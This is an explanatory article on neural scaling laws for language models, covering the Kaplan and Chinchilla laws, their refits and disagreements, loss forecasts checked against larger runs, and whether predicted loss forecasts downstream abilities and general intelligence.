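# Can neural scaling laws be extrapolated beyond the compute they were fitted on?

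## What a scaling law says and how it is used to forecast

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the network's size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Researchers obtain the formula by training a series of networks and fitting a curve to their errors. The best-known examples concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the core use of these curves as deciding how to divide limited computation between a bigger model and more data.

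Developers also extend the curve past the last run used to fit it, to forecast how a model that nobody has trained yet will perform. They rely on such forecasts before they commit to a large training run, and some writers extend the same curve much further, to forecast general AI.

### Loss and compute

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. If the probability were 0.1, the loss would be 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over all tokens in a long test text, so lower is better. This loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.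 *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Chang, gives its formula alongside the one for perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule estimates it. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

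C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

### What a power law implies

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, whose size depends on the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, with loss proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and a hundred times the compute multiplies it by about 0.79. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

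A power law is a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes. Much of its appeal to forecasters is that this line is easy to extend. But the line is straight only because each step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

On logarithmic axes, the loss curve cannot stay straight forever. No model can be certain what name follows "My neighbour is called", however much text it was trained on, so some error must remain. This remaining error is called the irreducible loss, and only the loss above it follows a power law.

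### The laws of 2017, 2020 and 2022

Power-law learning curves were known from theory well before language models grew large. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) measured them across several fields. The team cut training sets into slices that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model size for each slice and plotted that model's error, using about 50 years of processor time in total. Error followed a power law in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The exponents (leaving off the minus sign) were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas the team had expected 0.5 or 1 from theory, and language modelling had some of the smallest. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper.

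Hestness and colleagues also described how error changes across the full range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. As the data grows, the error falls as a power law and finally flattens out at its floor. None of their real applications had reached the floor, so they based the last part of this description on toy problems.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied the transformer, the network design that large language models use. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and their training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted separate laws for model size, dataset size and compute, each valid when the other two are not limiting performance.

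| What grows | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | × 0.84 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | × 0.80 |
| Compute, well divided | 0.050 | × 0.89 |

The trend in compute covered eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Varying the shape of the network, such as the ratio of its depth to its width, across a wide range changed the loss by only a few percent.

These formulas set no lower limit above zero on the loss, so Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formulas must fail at some point. At large enough scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, and the laws must break down at or before the point where the two predictions cross. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this happens at roughly 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a loss of about 1.7 nats, though the location was uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

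Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that an ideal predictor of the same text would still make. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

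With compute fixed, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, so one penalty shrinks as the other grows. The split that gives the lowest loss is the compute-optimal one. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, against the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most new compute into size. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, on the budget that DeepMind had earlier spent on Gopher, a model of 280 billion. The formula shows what was at stake:

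- Gopher, on 300 billion tokens: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla, which was trained on more, predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. However, Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set may have overlapped with the test text.

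The constants proved less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding β to two digits had added to the error. The refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, only about 0.03 above the old one. But that loss is 0.25 nats above the floor with the old constants and 0.16 with the new, so a formula can be nearly right about the loss of existing models and much further off about how much the loss can still fall.

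Hoffmann's law remains a reference point, but many developers now deliberately train smaller models on more data than the compute-optimal split recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3 that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The formula can still be used to predict the loss of such a model, but it was fitted to runs of no more than 500 billion tokens.

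### Making a forecast

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas describe forecasting with a scaling law as predicting a target model's loss by extrapolating from models that are easier to train. A developer first chooses a recipe, which consists of the architecture, the mix of text, and the hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate). The developer then uses that recipe to train small models at several compute budgets and records the final loss of each.

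The next step is to choose a formula and fit it to the results. In an invented example, runs at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP end with losses of 3.50 and 2.78. A pure power law and a power law with a floor at 1.7 can both pass through these two points.

| Compute (FLOP) | Pure power law | With a floor at 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ (fitted) | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| 10²¹ (fitted) | 2.78 | 2.78 |
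| 10²³ | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.75 | 2.09 |

A third run at 10²⁰ FLOP would barely help choose between the curves. They differ there by about 0.025, and Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at about 0.02. The gap is 0.14 a hundred times beyond the data and 0.33 ten thousand times beyond it. More runs over a wider range narrow the choice, so the span of the small models matters as much as their number. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* that, besides the formula, the training setup and the fitting method vary from study to study, and that each can change the fitted law and the conclusions people draw from it.

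The developer then uses the fitted curve to predict the loss at the large budget, preferably after checking that a curve fitted without the largest of the small runs predicts their losses accurately. Once the large model is trained, its final loss can be compared with the forecast.

When a model does worse than a scaling law predicts, it can be hard to tell whether the law is wrong or the model is poorly tuned. When the language models of Hestness and colleagues drifted above the fitted line on larger training sets, the team took this as a sign of poor hyperparameters, and retuning usually closed much of the gap. Retuning was sensible, but it means that the curve describes what a well-tuned run achieves, and a defender of the law can always blame a bad result on the tuning. The most informative forecasts are those recorded before the large run began.

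### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Such forecasts matter because large training runs are expensive. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), explained that they let teams propose training projects costing many millions of dollars, with reasonable confidence that the projects will produce "economically valuable systems". This reasoning assumes that a lower loss will bring capabilities that customers will pay for.

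The narrowest claim is that a scaling law can forecast loss, the only quantity it predicts directly, for one training recipe and one kind of test text. Even this claim rests on empirical support. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory behind their laws, it was difficult to determine when to trust them.

Forecasting abilities also requires a second relation, from loss to performance at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether abilities could be forecast. They compared falling loss to economic growth, which is smooth overall but doesn't show which technologies are behind it, and thought that steady gains in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. The writer Gwern Branwen's scaling hypothesis, that general intelligence would emerge from simple networks made large enough, requires this second relation to hold over a very long extrapolation.

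Whether progress in practice follows the curve depends on people and resources as much as on networks. A scaling law predicts the loss for a given amount of compute and text, not whether anyone will supply them. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens and about 22,500 times Gopher's compute. Developers also change their training methods. Since 2024 they have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs, which a curve fitted to text prediction does not cover.

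The answer may differ for each claim, and forecasts can be too high or too low. Loss could keep following its curve while useful abilities stall, or a new training method could produce abilities that no one had forecast from a loss curve.

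## How well fitted curves predict the loss of larger models

Several groups have predicted a model's loss from much smaller training runs and then trained the model to check. The best predictions were within one percent of the actual loss. Other curves fitted their data equally well but were inaccurate at larger scales, usually because the assumed minimum loss was wrong or the small models were poorly trained.

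### Forecasts checked against a later run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known case, a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted a power law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the irreducible loss. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results from that run. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. In the published chart, GPT-4's loss lies on the fitted curve.

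That is a very long extrapolation, but outsiders can check little of it. OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate but gave no error figure. The chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's, and the company withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The result covers only one large run and one kind of text.

Delphi, a suite of language models from the Marin project, allows a more open test because the team has published the models and the data behind its charts. According to the page for one of the models, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team preregistered a forecast for its largest run, which used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

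The accuracy of predictions for the Delphi runs depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the 81 smaller runs and predicted the loss of the seven larger ones with an average error of 0.149 nats. That is about three times the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla calculated from Hoffmann's published constants. The Delphi team's own forecast for the same seven runs had an average error of 0.018 nats. A hybrid method, in which a neural network corrected the Hoffmann fit, reduced the average error to 0.009 nats. Its error still grew as it extrapolated further, from 0.005 nats at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

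Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, applied the method to particle physics. Their transformer sorts jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into 210 classes. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 small training runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times that much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

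Those percentages overstate the formula's accuracy a little. Across the five models the measured loss fell only from 0.786 to 0.758, so guessing 0.77 every time would have been right to within about 2%. Predicting the size of the fall is a harder test. The formula predicted 0.024, and the measured fall was 0.028. That is still a decent forecast, and it is more surprising because Uslu and colleagues could not determine the floor; values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. Presumably curves with different floors still predicted similar losses that far beyond the fitted data.

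### Where Kaplan's laws contradict each other

Kaplan's compute law and data law conflict when a developer allocates compute as the team recommends. The amount of training text then grows only as C^0.26, where C is compute. Under the data law, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05.

Developers soon trained models close to the crossing, which Kaplan and colleagues had estimated at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla used 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds of that estimate, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 used about 7.2 × 10²³, assuming six operations per parameter per token. At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's compute law gives a loss of about 1.71, while Hoffmann's formula gives 1.94 and the 2024 refit 1.97. The comparison is rough because the two teams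 used different texts and different tokens, but Kaplan's law gives the lower loss, as the contradiction would suggest.

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text. That conjecture now looks weaker, because the crossing depends on how fast training text grows with compute. If text grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the same data law lets the loss fall as C^−0.048. This is almost as fast as the compute law predicts, so the two laws stay compatible over any realistic range of compute.

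### Why the two laws gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. For a thousand times more compute, the first exponent implies a model about 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times more text, and the second implies increasing both about 32 times. Both teams' power laws fitted their data cleanly, but at least one was misleading.

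Much of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws comes from how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary. These hardly matter in a large model, but Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimate that they make up half the total when a model has about 10 million other parameters. When they are left out, the relation between compute and the best model size is no longer a power law for small models, though a power law still fits it tolerably over a limited range.

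Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. So even if Hoffmann's law were exactly true, Kaplan's method would have given roughly the exponent Kaplan reported. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 or 0.74 depending only on how they counted parameters.

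Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the conflict by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up step by step, using more than 900 training runs in all. On one of their two collections of web text, the exponent moved like this:

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|
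| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

(The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's published figure includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed per training step. Without it, Kaplan's exponent was 0.88.)

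Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan et al. used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire ideal training run for the smallest ones. Those models needed extra text to finish warm-up, which made the best amount of text look too large at small compute budgets and seem to grow too slowly as budgets increased.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate later in training. Porian and colleagues found that the decay explained little, and Pearce and Song found the same in a small experiment.

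Hoffmann's advice held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways. The published constants are less reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that they imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted constants imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent from this formula. An interval that narrow would take some 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. The refit puts the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

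### What the floor does to a long forecast

The two laws differ in shape as well as in advice, since only Hoffmann's has a floor. The curves below write loss as a function of compute alone, with c as the base-10 logarithm of the compute in FLOP:

- No floor: L = 26.387 / 10^(0.05c)
- Floor at 1.69: L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c)

These curves come from an informal comparison whose author adjusted some terms to make them directly comparable. They illustrate the two shapes but are not the exact published laws.

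| Compute (FLOP) | No floor | Floor at 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10²³ | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 |

At 10²⁶ FLOP, the second curve is only 0.11 above its floor. No amount of compute could bring it down to 1.32.

The other constants differ too, but leaving out the floor is enough to produce the whole gap. If a researcher measured the second curve without any error at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP and drew a pure power law through the two points, the exponent would be 0.054, very close to Kaplan's, and the predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 1.25 instead of 1.80.

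The same error occurs with real models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five small models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and predicted the loss of the three largest. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%, and from 22% to 10% on a second set of Pythia models.

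A forecaster should therefore include a floor (the irreducible loss), but it is hard to estimate from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to independent samples of 128 runs each, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

Assumptions about the floor, the loss at which a fitted curve levels off, can change which model design looks better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers in a transformer, and one design scaled better over the sizes they tested. The extrapolated curves eventually favoured the other design when each had a separate floor, but the first stayed ahead when they shared one.

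The rest of the formula can be wrong as well. Hoffmann's law simply adds the penalty for limited size to the penalty for limited text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is not quite so. Hoffmann's formula was accurate in the middle of their grids of runs but several percent off at the corners, where size and text were most out of balance. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power k:

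L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Videau and colleagues' formula reduces to Hoffmann's law when k = 1. On three runs of about 10²² FLOP, roughly ten times the largest budget in the team's own grid, the new formula cut the average error from 5.17% to 0.70%. On seven large runs from another group's data, it cut the error only from 2.46% to 2.31%. The team has a good case that size and text interact, but the small improvement on the other group's data is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere.

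### Tuning, noise and error bars

Small models are attractive for fitting scaling laws because they take little compute to train, but they are also unusually sensitive to their hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues trained models at each size with randomly chosen hyperparameter settings to see how many settings they needed before a scaling law appeared. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but its forecasts were poor. The forecasts became accurate only with 256 settings, and the researchers tested them only up to 268 million parameters.

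This is because good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters.

Poor tuning therefore adds scatter and also tends to raise the losses of the smallest models most, which makes the fitted line too steep and the predicted loss of larger models too low. Consistent with this, Porian and colleagues found that shorter warm-up and better settings lowered the loss considerably at small scale but only marginally at larger scale.

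Unlike the earlier work, Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The two findings may be compatible, because a curve can predict loss well over a given range and still imply the wrong split of compute between model size and training text.

Even with well-tuned runs, several quite different curves may fit the results. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most extreme of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss.

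Part of that spread exists because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With Kaplan's exponent, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the loss by only about 12%. The 14-fold difference still matters to a developer who has to pay for the compute.

Some of the ambiguity arises because fitting programs stop short of the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal fit, but this does not remove the problem. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute. Delphi's forecast extrapolated about as far and was excellent, but its makers could not have known that it would be from a close fit to the small runs.

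Conventional error bars are not a reliable warning either. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) simulated data resembling the Pythia models and computed standard 95% intervals for scales beyond the fitted range. The intervals' joint coverage was only 61%. Joint coverage normally requires every held-out point to fall inside its interval at once, which is a stricter test than 95% for each point, so some shortfall was to be expected. But the standard calculation also assumes that the formula is correct, so its intervals leave out the error that matters most in extrapolation, which comes from the formula being wrong.

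Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead set the width of the interval from errors on runs held out of the fit. Their 90% intervals were wider and reached 89.7% coverage. But such methods normally assume that new errors will resemble the old ones, which nobody can check in advance for a much larger model.

### Deriving the exponents from language

A theory that explained the exponents would give forecasters a reason to trust the line beyond its having been straight so far. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers one for models limited by their amount of training text. It starts from two properties of the text. Once a model knows the previous n tokens, the uncertainty about the next token that more context could still remove shrinks as n^−γ. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β. In a sample of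 P tokens, random noise hides correlations smaller than about P^(−1/2), so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Its loss above the floor then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). This exponent matched the learning curves of small transformers on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles without any constant being adjusted to fit, although estimating γ required trained models. The result justifies extending a data curve for the same kind of text, as long as both statistical patterns continue at longer distances. Different text needs new measurements. The derivation also assumes that the network quickly learns to use the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail in shallow networks, so a new architecture would need its own check. The theory doesn't cover training that rewards good outputs instead of predicting text. Where it does apply, it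 gives the slope of the curve, but the floor still has to be estimated.

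## Whether predicted loss tells us what a model can do

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do, because most tokens in a test text have little to do with skills like solving equations. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast scores on downstream tasks, such as exam questions and coding problems, from either loss or compute.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

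When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss, it also forecast how well the model would write code. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. From models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average log pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is compute, α and k are fitted constants, and the average runs over a group of problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before the run. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI charted, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

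OpenAI left out some problems because the method uses the logarithm of a model's success rate, which is undefined when that rate is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will usually have a measured rate of zero in 100 attempts. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method can forecast how a weak skill will improve, but not when larger models will gain a skill that the small models show no sign of.

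Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. In one such task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome is misleading. Suppose someone stakes $10 on a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses. The bet was still a good one, but a model that judges by the result will get this wrong. Larger models had done worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

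### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

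Wei and colleagues' most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the architectural changes they had suggested. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that more scale will not help. Wei and colleagues also noted that better training data could lower the scale at which an ability appears.

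In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Average tokens right | All ten right |
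|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the second and third rows, the number of correct tokens rises by less than a fifth, while the share of perfect answers rises more than fivefold. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. The approximation treats errors as independent, which real errors are not, but it matched the shape of the published curves.

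Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and even the smallest model scored above chance when they added more test questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The sudden gains of LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit for the probabilities a model assigns to the options. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, not that emergence never happens.

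Their account shows how smooth progress can produce a jump, but a forecaster still needs to know p for the larger model on that kind of question, and the average loss on general text does not provide it. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this when the scores would start to rise. All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right choice, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

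Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 2% to 4% while that of a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on five model families. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer only with the other options. Switching to the Brier score did not help, so the smoother scoring recommended in 2023 is not enough to make such tests predictable.

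Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, present the best evidence that some jumps in ability are real. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold also appeared on the exam questions when the team used a continuous score, the probability assigned to the right answer.

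The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve it just by becoming less confident in wrong guesses. With four options, a model scores 2 if it is certain of a wrong answer and 0.75 if it gives each option equal probability.

In the same experiment, Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on those four tests. Someone who had only those 28 models could have predicted a larger model's loss, but not that it would pass the tests.

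### How well recent forecasts of test scores did

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve when plotted against loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The trends also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the text used to measure loss affected which of two collections of web text, C4 or RedPajama, seemed to give better scores at a given loss. A test of common sense had an irregular trend in one research project and a clean one in another. But some of the irregularity may come from experiments that cover too narrow a range of losses. In one project, the range was too small for any trend to show on a set of yes-or-no questions.

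Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple got much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing, then related accuracy directly to compute without using loss. Their formula was the same kind that OpenAI used for code. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times that compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

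The conditions of this test were favourable. Every model used the same data mixture and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and the team excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. The extrapolation was also only 6.7 times, which is less than one order of magnitude.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to predict how often the one trained with the most compute would solve mathematics problems. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the minimum was closer to a thirtieth.

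Their fitted curve for the negative logarithm of the pass rate also has a floor, which is about 2 for a single attempt. That floor implies that Pythia models could not solve more than about 14% of the problems on the first try, whatever their compute. GPT-4 scored 92% on the full benchmark. The comparison isn't fair, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's data and prompted it to reason step by step. But it does show that a limit fitted to one way of training and prompting models can't be used to predict what another can achieve.

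The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Krajewski's forecasts extrapolated much less far than the hundredfold limit that Schaeffer and Levi's team found. OpenAI went ten times beyond that limit, but on problems it had grouped by difficulty and that small models could sometimes solve. Lourie, Hu and Cho judged each task separately, including tasks on which small models show little ability, whereas an average over benchmarks can hide the ones that scale unpredictably.

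*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the error comes from the step between loss and ability. It gave the usual S-shaped curves the true future loss of each model, so any remaining error had to come from this step. Across 66 tasks, the curves were off by 3.56 points on average, and their error was around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. A neural network given the probabilities of individual tokens, along with the scores from the first fifth of the run, was off by only 1.99 points. Average loss evidently leaves out information about abilities. But the network needs a training run that is already under way, so it cannot replace a forecast made before training begins.

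### Whether low enough loss brings general ability

The claim that scaling will produce general intelligence goes much further than any of these forecasts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

The best-known argument for the claim is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3. Its premise is that human writing depends on logic, causes, people's motives and facts about the world, so predicting it perfectly would require understanding those things. During training, a model learns the easy patterns first, starting with letter frequencies, then spelling, then grammar. The remaining patterns are hard to learn and contribute little to the average loss. By Gwern's estimate, a model that always matches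 "he" and "she" to the right names has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses. He concludes that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence.

Gwern's argument also requires a network to learn to reason instead of memorising. He thinks it will because memorising eventually takes too much room. A network can store thousands of sums, but not every sum on the internet, and at some point a general method of addition is more compact. If loss then keeps falling until the model predicts text as well as people do, which he puts at about 0.7 bits per character, he sees no grounds for denying that it understands.

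He raised serious doubts himself. Learning the deep patterns might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He also knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities GPT-3 would gain, or who could predict this for its successors.

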